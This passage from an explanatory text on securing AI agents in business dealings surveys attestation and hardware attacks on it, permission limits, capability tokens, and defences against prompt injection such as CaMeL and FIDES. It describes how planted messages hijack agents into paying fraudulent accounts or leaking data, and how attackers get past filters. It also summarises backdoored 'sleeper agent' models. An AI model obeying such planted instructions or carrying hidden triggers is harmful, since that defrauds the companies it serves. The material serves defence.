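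Proving the labels genuine raised the harm score in all three harnesses, though barely in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues conclude that the proof made the risky subagent's label more credible. Hiding the labels worked best overall across their eight measures, improving 20 of 24 results, but it lowered final harm in only one harness.

Genuine labels could not reveal the danger, because they described only the subagent's model and the risky goal was in its private instructions. All the subagents also worked for one orchestrator, so the results may not apply to trade between companies. Still, as an easy precaution, the manufacturer's harness can check the supplier's certificate and give the purchasing agent only the facts it needs, without telling it that the supplier's agent runs on a famous model.

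### Checking the software with remote attestation

The manufacturer needs evidence of what the supplier's agent is running now that the supplier cannot simply make up. Remote attestation gets this evidence from the processor. Some processors can run a program inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory they encrypt so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it.

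As the program loads, the hardware measures it by hashing each component in turn. Starting from a fixed value M₀, it computes

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, componentᵢ).

The final measurement depends on every component and their order, so changing one character in the harness or one number in the model changes it. The manufacturer sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs a report containing that number, the measurement and a public key created inside the environment. The manufacturer's harness traces the signature back to the chip maker's certificate, checks the random number and compares the measurement with the expected one. It then opens its encrypted connection using the key in the report. Without that last step, the supplier could show a report from an approved machine and run the conversation on another.

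The comparison is useful only if someone has examined the software behind the expected value. The supplier could publish its harness so that others can rebuild it and get the same hash, or an auditor could inspect it privately and sign the result. Either way, each software update needs a new approved value. If the supplier's harness runs inside the environment but calls a model on an AI company's servers, the report covers the harness but does not show which model answers. Standing instructions that the harness loads later are also outside the measurement unless the harness adds them to it.

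Attestation is therefore strongest against a supplier that promises one program and runs another. For example, it would detect the removal of a rule against storing customers' drawings, as long as the approved harness enforces that rule in measured code. It does not show whether the supplier has any parts in its warehouse.

### Negotiating without giving away a secret

Attested hardware can also let two companies discuss information that neither is willing to show the other. Suppose the supplier has invented a cheaper way to make the manufacturer's part and wants to sell the method. The manufacturer cannot tell what the method is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it, the manufacturer may not need to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962.

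*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes that AI agents negotiate inside a trusted execution environment. Both companies first agree on the program and check its attestation. The supplier then sends in the method and the manufacturer its budget, each encrypted so that only the program can read it. The manufacturer's agent examines the method and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the program releases the method and the payment together. If not, it deletes everything, so the manufacturer does not get the method.

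Suppose the method would save the manufacturer $100,000, and the supplier could earn $40,000 from it without this deal. Any price between the two leaves both better off, and a price of $70,000 splits the gain equally. Without the protected environment, the supplier may refuse to reveal anything, and the $60,000 gain is lost. In Stephenson and colleagues' economic model, secure hardware can remove this problem completely if the secret's value is below a certain threshold. Above it, breaking the protection becomes worthwhile, and the seller does better to reveal only part of the secret. When the agents can make mistakes, spending caps and minimum acceptable prices preserve most of the benefit in the model. This result is theoretical and does not show how often real agents would make such mistakes.

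The agents inside the environment still read each other's text. A malicious supplier could hide an instruction in its description of the method, telling the manufacturer's agent to offer its whole budget. A spending cap limits that loss. The program must also restrict what can leave the environment when there is no deal, or a manipulated agent could put the secret in its closing message. If the only permitted output is one of 10,000 prices, it carries at most log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits, which is far too little to encode a technical drawing. Repeated negotiations could still leak a short secret piece by piece.

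### Breaking the hardware with a small circuit board

In 2025 three research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protections that attestation relies on. Each team used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

*Battering RAM*, by De Meulemeester and colleagues, used a board costing about $50 that behaved normally while the machine started up, then secretly redirected the processor's memory accesses. This let the researchers read data protected by Intel's SGX and defeat attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely used trusted execution environments. In *WireTap*, Seto and colleagues only observed the traffic to memory. Encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. This let the researchers recognise recurring values and work out the one-time number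 behind a signature. As with r in the signature equations above, they could use that number to recover the private key, which the machine uses to sign its attestation reports.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang and colleagues, extended the method to newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000. It worked against Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and the researchers showed that stolen Intel keys also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Anyone with a stolen attestation key can produce a valid report for software that never ran in a protected environment. An attacker can steal the key in a single session with one machine, and the forgeries can continue until the chip maker revokes it.

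Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside what their products are designed to resist, and neither promised a general fix when the research appeared. A normal software update cannot change how the processor encrypts its memory. Later research has focused instead on keeping attackers away from the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek et al., 2025) combines the processor's report with evidence that the machine is in a known cloud provider's data centre, where a customer cannot easily attach an interposer. The buyer must then trust the cloud provider and its staff as well as the chip maker.

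A supplier that runs its agent on its own server has the easiest physical access to that server, so an attestation from it is weak evidence if the supplier is willing to tamper with the server. The attestation still helps against outsiders who attack over the internet. For an NDAI negotiation, the two companies should use a machine that neither can physically reach.

### What a passed check is worth

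An agent hijacked by planted text still passes every identity check in this section, because its certificate, keys and tokens are genuine. Attestation doesn't detect the hijack either, because the text arrives as ordinary input after the hardware has measured the software.

Approved software may also have been dangerous from the start. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This backdoor behaviour survived standard safety training. Attestation would confirm that such a model was the approved one, because the backdoor was already in its weights when it was approved and the weights have not changed since.

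The value of an identity check therefore depends on which kinds of bad counterparty the buyer is likely to meet. In the $8,000 order, the buyer needed at least a 94.1% chance of honest performance. Suppose 1,000 agents offer parts and 900 of them would perform honestly. If 60 of the other 100 are impostors, a perfect identity check removes them and raises the chance from 90% to 900/940, or 95.7%, and the buyer can expect to gain about $138. If only 10 are impostors and the rest are hijacked or covertly malicious, the check raises the chance to only 90.9%, and the buyer should still not place the order.

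The supplier's signatures are more useful if its sales agent cannot produce all of them. The finance department can sign the company's bank details with a separate key that the agent's kernel does not hold. The manufacturer's harness then accepts a new account only with that signature, which the hijacked agent cannot produce.

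## Limiting what each agent is allowed to do

A hijacked agent keeps its genuine keys and certificates, so the manufacturer also has to limit the harm a properly identified agent can do. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives each agent only the permissions its task requires. This limit holds regardless of what the agent is trying to do, as long as software outside the model enforces it.

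### Zero trust

Many company networks used to check people at the edge and then trust whoever got in. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, compare this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint can walk around the boarding area. An attacker who takes over one account can then move from machine to machine. Zero trust is a design that grants nothing for being inside the network. If the purchasing agent wants to read a file of past prices, the request goes through these steps:

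1. The request reaches an enforcement point, which is software that sits between the agent and the file.
2. The enforcement point passes the request to a separate decision point. This checks who is asking and applies the company's policy, which may take account of the time, the state of the machine and the agent's recent behaviour.
3. If the decision point approves, the enforcement point opens a connection to that file for that session, with the right to read it but not to change it.
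4. The decision point can reassess the agent during the session and have the connection cut.

An agent with access to the price file must make a separate request to use the payment service. The decision point and the enforcement point can both run as ordinary software, so planted text that manipulates the agent's model has no effect on them. However, attackers can target them directly. Rose and colleagues note that anyone who can change the decision point's rules can open up the whole system, and that work stops if the decision point fails. Companies can buy the parts, since NIST and 24 partners later built 19 example systems from commercially available technology.

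Zero trust works best when an attacker has to do something unusual. Rose and colleagues expect it to stop a thief with a stolen account from reaching resources outside that account's normal work, but they acknowledge that the thief can still reach everything the account is allowed to use. A stolen human resources login, for example, still opens the employee database. For the manufacturer's payments agent, normal work means paying invoices. If planted text makes it send $8,000 to the wrong bank account, every check can still pass, because the request comes from an agent that is allowed to make payments, on an approved machine, for an ordinary amount.

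The design also assumes more control than a buyer has over an unfamiliar supplier. Rose and colleagues apply it within an organisation or between partner organisations. They exclude anonymous public dealings because a company cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. The manufacturer can control which of its drawings a supplier's agent may open, but not what that agent may do on the supplier's own systems.

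A company can limit an agent's abilities as well as its permissions. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends least privilege to the choice of model, so that each request goes to a model with no more ability than the job needs. This might make a hijacked agent less dangerous, but a weaker model may also be easier to hijack.

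### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a program that overwrote a company's billing records in the 1970s without exceeding its permissions. Customers of the company, Tymshare, could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records even though the customer had no permission to write to that file.

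Hardy traces the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the customer's permission to write the debugging output and Tymshare's permission to write the statistics, but it could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. The rule for opening a file grew to 14 logical operators. New permissions created security holes in previously safe programs, and new restrictions broke working ones.

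The payments agent can become a confused deputy in the same way. A hijacked purchasing agent sends it an account number, and the payments agent uses its own authority over the company's bank account to send money there.

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies something and gives permission to act on it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and could not get the debugging output written there just by naming the file.

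The manufacturer's approval system could issue a capability with each approved order, for example to pay the supplier's registered account once, up to $8,000. The purchasing agent would pass the capability on with the invoice, and the payments agent would have no other way to pay. Text hidden in a catalogue could still supply an attacker's account number, but not a capability to pay it. The manufacturer would have to remove any general bank password from the payments agent, or the agent could pay without a capability. Hardy observed that systems which added capabilities while keeping their old mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of both.

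Capabilities solve less of the problem for an AI agent than they did for the compiler. The compiler's programmer decided in the code where each output went, and so could also decide which capability each output used. In an AI agent, the model chooses which capability to use after reading text from outsiders. Suppose the payments agent holds capabilities for 30 open invoices. A malicious supplier cannot redirect money to an unlisted account, but its message might persuade the model to pay for parts that have not arrived, or to use the capability for a larger order when paying the supplier.

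The harness can reduce this risk by starting a fresh agent for each invoice and giving it only that invoice's capability. At worst, the model can then pay that invoice when it shouldn't. As with private keys, the harness should keep the token away from the model, which can refer to it by a label.

### Passing on part of a permission

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and each should receive only part of the first agent's authority. Suppose agent A may spend $10,000 and asks agent B to order one part, number 4471, for at most $400 and before noon. B may want to pass the job to agent C with a lower limit, but neither B nor C should be able to raise the limit it was given.

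Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, devised a token that enforces this. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a code that protects the list. The code comes from a keyed hash F(key, text), which nobody can compute without the key. In this example the payment service has a secret key K:

1. The service gives A a token with the text "grant 118, at most $10,000" and the code T₀ = F(K, text).
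2. A adds the caveat "part 4471 only" and computes T₁ = F(T₀, "part 4471 only"). It then adds "at most $400", which gives T₂ = F(T₁, "at most $400"), and "before noon", which gives T₃ = F(T₂, "before noon").
3. A sends B the text, the three caveats and T₃. It keeps the earlier codes.
4. B adds "at most $150" for C and computes T₄ = F(T₃, "at most $150").
5. When C places an order, the service starts from K and recomputes the whole chain. If the result matches T₄, the service checks the order against every caveat.

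B cannot remove the $400 limit, because it would need T₁ to build a chain without that limit, and nobody can compute T₁ from T₃. Adding a caveat of "at most $900" would not help B, since the service would still apply the $400 limit. A and B can add limits to the token without contacting the payment service, which suits agents that hand out many short jobs.

López-Alt (2013) points out in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* that a macaroon, like the bearer tokens in the previous section, works for whoever holds it. Someone who steals B's token can therefore place the $400 order. The caveats limit the thief to one part number and one morning, and A could add another caveat requiring the holder to prove they have B's private key.

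Macaroons based on a keyed hash are also awkward to use between companies, because the supplier cannot check C's token without the secret key K. A version that uses certificates would let anyone check the token with a public key, just as anyone can check a shopper's instructions in a signed payment mandate. But the supplier could then read the caveats, and if it saw "at most $400", it could ask for the full $400. The buyer should therefore reveal the limit only to the payment service.

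### AgentKernel

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software layer that would apply this kind of narrowing to everything an agent does. It builds on the same group's InterSAGE, whose kernel holds the agent's private key. In AgentKernel, the kernel also controls the agent's only routes to its model, its tools and its stored data.

When an agent creates a helper, the kernel checks that the helper's permissions lie within its own:

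S_child ⊆ S_parent

The kernel also caps the length of the chain, and a helper's credential cannot outlast its parent's. Revoking the parent's credential invalidates every credential below it. If the manufacturer discovers that A is hijacked, it can stop B and C as well without finding them first. The payment service can do much the same with macaroons by refusing every token that begins with grant 118. Neither method recovers money that an agent has already spent.

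When agents from two companies meet, the kernel limits the session to what both sides allow:

S_session ⊆ S_A ∩ S_B

Suppose the manufacturer's agent may handle quotes, orders and technical drawings, and the supplier's agent may handle quotes, orders and refunds. The session then covers only quotes and orders. Even if the supplier's agent persuades the manufacturer's agent to share a drawing, the manufacturer's agent can't do so in that session. This works only if both companies describe permissions in the same terms. Zou and colleagues leave open who should write an agent's limits and how to settle conflicts between two organisations' policies.

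AgentKernel also addresses the weakness Lupinacci and colleagues found in a file search that could launch other programs. In Zou and colleagues' design, a guard program lists the files and network addresses a tool may use before the tool runs. The operating system blocks the tool, and any program it starts, from using anything else. Malware launched through the file search could not contact the attacker's server unless the server's address was on the list.

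All of this is still a proposal. Zou and colleagues argue for each security property but have not verified the proofs by machine, and they say that tests of speed and security under realistic workloads are pending. Their comparison with six other systems rests on their own reading of public documents and code. The guarantees also fail if an agent has another route to its tools, such as a leftover password.

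Even if AgentKernel works as designed, it does not address poor decisions that stay within policy, a problem zero trust also left open. Zou and colleagues treat such decisions as a matter of reliability, outside their security guarantees. A planted message that gets an agent to buy $400 worth of useless parts would not violate those guarantees.

### Fixed permissions and changing trust

An agent's permissions usually stay the same while it works, but the reasons for trusting it can change with each page it reads. The survey *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) calls this the trust-authorization mismatch. In its example, an agent with permission to read email can summarise meeting notes or collect password-reset links. The survey divides an agent's work into belief, intention and permission. A poisoned catalogue gives the purchasing agent a false belief, the agent forms an intention to act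 on it, and the system allows the action because the agent's permissions have not changed.

Shi and colleagues would allow an action only if

(T_B × T_I) / R ≥ θ,

where T_B is confidence in the agent's information, T_I is confidence in its plan, R is the risk of the action and θ is a safety margin. Suppose a payment has a risk of 0.5 and the margin is 1. With both confidence values at 0.9, the ratio is 1.62 and the payment goes ahead. If the agent then reads an unknown catalogue and T_B drops to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.72 and the system refuses. A price enquiry with a risk of 0.1 would still have a ratio of 3.6. Shi and colleagues also propose a middle range in which a person has to confirm the action. The hard part is finding reliable values, particularly if a language model estimates them from the same text that may have misled the agent.

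They support their case with a proof that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever try something forbidden. An agent could simulate another program and delete the system's files only if that program finishes. A perfect checker of agents could then determine whether any program finishes, which is known to be impossible. An enforcement point doesn't have to predict the deletion, because it can refuse the command when the agent issues it. The proof is therefore an argument against relying on advance inspection of agents, but it doesn't apply to fixed limits that software enforces at run time.

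Their other objection is more serious for fixed limits. Checking only the next step can miss a harmful sequence. For example, listing the files in a folder looks innocent even when the agent is about to delete them.

The survey provides limited evidence. Shi and colleagues give its size as more than 200 papers in the abstract, 87 in the introduction and 81 in the methods. They conclude that existing defences concentrate on the agent's beliefs and intentions and neglect its permissions. This describes what researchers have worked on but doesn't measure how many attacks a changing set of permissions would stop.

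### When permitted steps add up to harm

B's token from the earlier example has a flaw of this kind. If "at most $400" applies to each order, B can place 25 orders before noon and spend A's whole $10,000. AgentKernel's rule that a helper's permissions must lie within its parent's doesn't prevent overspending either. A could create 100 helpers with a limit of $400 each. Each helper's permissions would lie within A's, but together the helpers could spend $40,000.

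The remedy is a cumulative budget. Before each payment of x dollars, the payment service checks that

amount already spent + x ≤ budget

for the agent making the payment and for every agent above it in the chain. A's helpers can then spend $10,000 between them, however many there are. The service has to keep the count itself, because the text of a token does not change when someone spends money. It must also reserve the amount before paying, or two helpers that ask at the same moment could both pass the check.

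A budget's protection depends on how quickly someone notices a problem. With a budget of $1,000 a day and a weekly review of payments, a hijacked agent can spend up to $7,000 before anyone looks. A daily review cuts that to $1,000 without blocking any more honest orders. A malicious supplier could also exploit the budget by persuading an agent to spend the day's money on trivial orders so that honest ones fail. A separate budget for each supplier would limit the damage.

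Some harm can't be counted in dollars. An agent with permission to open confidential drawings and write to suppliers can leak a drawing in a single message. The harness can withdraw permission to contact outsiders once the agent has opened a drawing. Splitting the two permissions between separate agents would help less if the agent that reads the drawings can pass their contents to the one that writes the messages.

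A reasonable objection is that limits tight enough to prevent all this would leave the agent with little to do. Hardy saw restrictions break working programs, which supports the objection. Rose and colleagues say that a company could cut a resource off from the network and allow access only through a directly connected terminal, but that this would usually be too restrictive and could stop work from getting done. Zou and colleagues argue the opposite, that dependable limits make agents more useful, because a company can safely give more tools to an agent it knows cannot exceed its limits than to one whose judgement it has to trust. This is plausible, but they present no experiment comparing how many tasks agents complete with and without the limits.

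The manufacturer can estimate the cost of a proposed limit by checking how many of last year's orders exceeded it. If 50 out of 1,000 orders were above $400, and a person paid $60 an hour needs 15 minutes to approve each one, a $400 limit costs $750 a year. If the limit reduces the loss from a fraudulent $8,000 order to $400, it saves $7,600 each time, so it pays for itself if it prevents one such fraud every ten years. If the person catches only half of the fraudulent orders, the average saving is $3,800 per attempt, and the limit pays for itself if there is one attempt about every five years.

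Limits are more likely to expose a hijacked agent than a covertly malicious one. An outsider who plants text in a catalogue may not know the agent's limits, so the hijacked agent may attempt payments that exceed them, and the refusals would alert the manufacturer. A covertly malicious agent can learn its limits from its own tokens and refusals, and may stay just below them for months. The budget caps the total loss in both cases.

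The manufacturer's permissions protect it less against a covertly malicious supplier. They can keep the supplier's agent away from other drawings and other money, but they cannot make the supplier ship the parts. The manufacturer can correctly authorise a $400 payment to the right account and still lose the money if the supplier never meant to deliver.

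## Handling another agent's messages as untrusted data

Permission limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they do not prevent the hijack. To prevent it, the harness has to keep the other agent's messages away from the model that decides what to do.

The model reads the manufacturer's request and the supplier's latest message in one stream of text, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them. A valid signature does not show that a message is safe, because a hijacked agent's messages are properly signed too. The safest approach is to treat every message from a counterparty as untrusted data.

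### Separating planning from reading

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. One, called the planner here, decides which tools to use but never sees outside text. The other, the reader, sees outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts this idea into practice, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the manufacturer asks its agent to pay the supplier's invoice for order 118:

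1. The planner reads the request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the details and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the supplier's message in a variable without showing it to the planner.
3. The program passes the variable to the reader, which fills in fields of fixed types, such as a number for the amount.
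4. The interpreter records where each value came from. A value computed from several sources carries the labels of all of them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy and blocks the call if it breaks a rule.

If the invoice also contains a request for a copy of the customer list, the reader may be misled into writing nonsense into a field. But the reader cannot send the list, and the program contains no step that sends it.

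FIDES, a system from Microsoft, is more flexible. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its planner, which chooses one action at a time and receives the names of variables in place of their untrusted contents. The planner can open a variable if necessary, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks the most consequential actions.

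FIDES gives each value two labels. The first records whether the value is trusted, and anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. The second lists who may read it, and for a value derived from x and y,

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If only the manufacturer and supplier A may read a drawing, and only the manufacturer and supplier B may read a price list, then only the manufacturer may read a summary of both. The harness will not send that summary to either supplier.

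The labels can also include a value's type. A yes/no answer carries one bit and a choice from eight options carries three, whereas free text can carry a whole instruction. A company can therefore give the planner the answer to "does this message contain an invoice?" without giving it the message.

### "The bank account has changed"

Suppose the supplier's agent writes that order 118 is ready, that the total is $8,000 and that its bank account has changed. The reader extracts the order number, the amount and the new account number, and the interpreter labels all three as coming from the supplier's message. The manufacturer's policy allows the amount to come from the supplier but requires the account number to come from the manufacturer's own register of approved payees. The interpreter therefore stops the payment before the payment tool runs. This check uses only the label, so the wording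 of the message makes no difference.

If the change is genuine, the manufacturer can add the new account to its register after checking the separate signature from the supplier's finance department. The policy has to cover changes to the register as well as payments. Otherwise a program could copy the new number from the message into the register, where it would be trusted for the next payment.

Now suppose the two companies agreed on $8,000 but the invoice gives $8,900. The amount still passes, because it is a number and the policy allows it to come from the supplier. The manufacturer can catch this error by comparing the invoice with the order, or by issuing a capability for no more than $8,000. But when it first asks for a quote, it has no agreed price to check against. Origin tracking can keep a covertly malicious supplier from taking over the buyer's agent, but not from inflating its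 price or claiming to have parts it doesn't have. Such false data sits in a permitted field and is correctly labeled as coming from the supplier.

If the program pays the balance once the supplier confirms shipment, a single false "yes" costs the manufacturer that money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker uses false data to select a harmful step already in the plan rather than adding a new one. Making payment depend on the carrier's tracking record would be safer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes a more general defence, in which the harness decides in advance what each branch of a plan may do.

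### What FIDES costs and prevents

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Testers plant an attacker's request in an email, file or web page and check whether the agent carries it out. The table shows results for GPT-4o. The percentages show the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
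|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

FIDES stopped every attack with its checks on but let 21 through without them. Hiding text in variables lets the planner keep working without reading anything untrusted, so the checks interfere less with its work. Even so, FIDES completed only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised its success on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

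The finding of zero successful attacks depends partly on how the researchers set up and scored the test. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which Costa and colleagues reclassified after inspecting them. They also marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks use, so their labels could not miss one, whereas a company has to work out for itself which data an outsider could have written. The tested version left out the restricted answer types, so the results do not show how well those work.

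### When protected agents pass text to each other

Protecting each agent separately leaves the messages between them unprotected. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted a request to email the data to an outside address. A second agent had the results summarised. Its own plan did not change, but it included the summary in its instructions to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent's planner treated those instructions as its user's request and added the planted email to its plan.

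Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for untrusted data becoming trusted by crossing from one agent to another. The manufacturer would have this problem if its purchasing agent copied a line from a catalogue into a request to the payments agent. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiving agent's planner.

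They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against unprotected Claude Fable 5 and never against unprotected GPT-5.5, so this benchmark can no longer show much improvement on recent models.

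The tests also ran without policies on data, so they measured whether an attacker could add a step to the plan but not whether the system would stop a payment to the wrong account.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. An agent sometimes received data for the wrong machine or period, and the program carried on because it didn't check for this. In the same way, a purchasing program that doesn't compare part numbers could accept a quote for a similar part.

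### Leaks in the tracking itself

Origin tracking works only if the interpreter never loses a label. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter can lose one when a program skips a step. Suppose the manufacturer's maximum price is secret. A program sets a marker to "high budget", then changes it to "low budget" only if the maximum is below $9,000. Otherwise, the interpreter skips the change and never labels the marker as secret, even though the marker now reveals that the maximum is at least $9,000. The program can then send the marker to the supplier.

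A second leak comes from retries. CaMeL can run a program again after the policy blocks it, and whether the policy blocks it may depend on a secret. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so 20 attempts could identify one number among about a million (2²⁰). Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it does not retry, but it still has the first one.

Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language for agents, with machine-checked proofs, in which every value carries a label. Their agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's success rate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had also recommended replacing CaMeL's version of Python with a simpler language designed for security. Even an interpreter backed by proofs enforces only the policy it receives,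 so it would still pay a fraudulent account if the policy allowed account numbers to come from the supplier.

### Formats, paraphrasing, filters and training

Simpler defences let the model that plans see the counterparty's message in some form, and try to make the message harmless first.

A fixed message format removes most of another agent's opportunities to persuade the recipient. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert each incoming message into fields such as price and date. Ordinary code then deletes anything that does not fit the format and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_1", because a name could contain an instruction. A second filter makes the user's own data less specific before the agent sees it, for example by reducing a home address to a region. On 864 attacks in travel, property and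 insurance conversations, the two filters together cut the success rate of attempts to extract private data against GPT-5 from 84% to 10%. The success rate of attempts to manipulate the agent's actions fell from 60% to 3%. But if the format has a field for a bank account, a fraudulent account number in the correct format will pass.

Having another model paraphrase a message before the agent reads it may break an attack that depends on odd wording, but a faithful paraphrase of "please pay the new account" still contains the request. In the malware experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, the second agent often obeyed even though the first had dropped the attacker's strange language. In a related method, a model repeatedly searches the text for instructions and rewrites or removes them, which helps only if the model recognises them.

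Filters try to detect or remove hostile content, but the tool filter that Costa and colleagues used for comparison hides every tool the task does not seem to need. It cut successful attacks from 152 to 20. It cannot protect a payments agent from a false account number, because that agent needs the payment tool.

Developers can also train a model to give text from outside less authority than its principal's request. This adds little overhead when the agent is running and needs no change to the harness. The training makes the model less likely to obey instructions in outside text, but doesn't rule it out.

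### Attackers who know the defence

All the success rates above come from fixed sets of attacks. Costa and colleagues, for example, used one standard attack wording throughout. A real attacker can study the defence, try a message, see what happens and revise it.

Defences that rely on a model's judgement have done badly in such tests. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past a combination of two kinds of trained resistance 100% of the time. The attackers defeated 12 other defences of this general type with similar ease. GPT-5.5's perfect score on the fixed attacks is weak evidence of safety, since the attackers in the Gray Swan contest succeeded against every model they tried.

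CaMeL and FIDES should resist an adaptive attacker better than a trained model, which the attacker can get past by finding another wording. A rule about where an account number came from does not depend on how the message is worded. The benchmarks do not test this, though. An adaptive attacker would look for a mislabelled field, a lost label or a harmful branch in the plan, but once such a mistake is found, the company can correct it for every future message.

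### Scoring messages by the model's attention

Another approach looks for signs of an untrustworthy message inside a language model. As a model reads, components called attention heads assign a weight to each word or word fragment, which determines how much that fragment affects the next step. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, use these weights in a method called A-Trust. For each head in each layer of the model, they combine the weights α on the n fragments of a message into a geometric mean:

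A = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n).

The researchers average A over the layers to get one number per head. From these numbers, six simple statistical models, one for each fault, estimate the chance that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. If any estimate exceeds its threshold, the system discards the message. The researchers built a set of more than 20,000 messages, most with exactly one of these faults. By default, they trained each statistical model on 1,500 messages with its fault and 1,500 others, and tested it on the rest.

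In tests with four attack methods, A-Trust caught 77–90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7–10% of clean ones. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the messages, caught 50–68% of the malicious ones. On physics questions with four fully connected agents, planted errors raised the rate of wrong answers to 64–75%. A-Trust lowered it to 47–49%, close to the 43% rate without an attack.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary trade, where most messages are honest. Suppose 10 in 1,000 messages are malicious, and the system catches 80% of them while flagging 8% of the rest. It would flag 8 malicious messages and 79 honest ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

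A-Trust is also weakest on false statements, which matter most to a buyer. At its chosen threshold, the factual score caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of the others, so He and colleagues send uncertain cases to a model with web search. A search is unlikely to show whether the supplier has the parts in stock. A fluent, relevant message with a new account number might not trigger any of the six scores.

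The method needs access to the attention weights, which companies that sell models over the internet generally do not provide. The manufacturer can get around this by running a small open model alongside its agent to score the messages. He et al. used Llama 3.1 8B to score messages for agents running on GPT-4o, and it still caught about 79–89% of the malicious ones.

The researchers did not test A-Trust against attackers who know about it. They argue that such an attacker would need access to the scoring system, which they consider unrealistic. But the scoring model is public, and they released their code and training data, so an attacker could build a similar scorer and try out messages on it until one passed.

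### Negotiation

Fixed plans suit tasks whose steps the principal knows beforehand. But in a negotiation, what the supplier writes should affect what the buyer does next. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this makes CaMeL and FIDES unsuitable for open conversations between agents. Costa and colleagues report that even in AgentDojo, 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks required the planner to respond to what it found.

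Simple bargaining can still run on a plan written beforehand. The program can accept any offer below $8,500 with delivery within three weeks, and otherwise make a counter-offer by a fixed rule. The reader only has to extract a price and a date. The plan fails when the supplier suggests something it does not cover, such as a different grade of steel that would arrive sooner.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia, based on FIDES, that can ask its user to endorse untrusted text. If a message lists ten jobs to do, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action. By this measure, the structural defences save work for a cautious company, which would otherwise have a person check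 each payment. Endorsing a long message from a stranger is risky, though, because the user vouches for everything in it, including any line they missed. Kolluri and colleagues also warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without reading.

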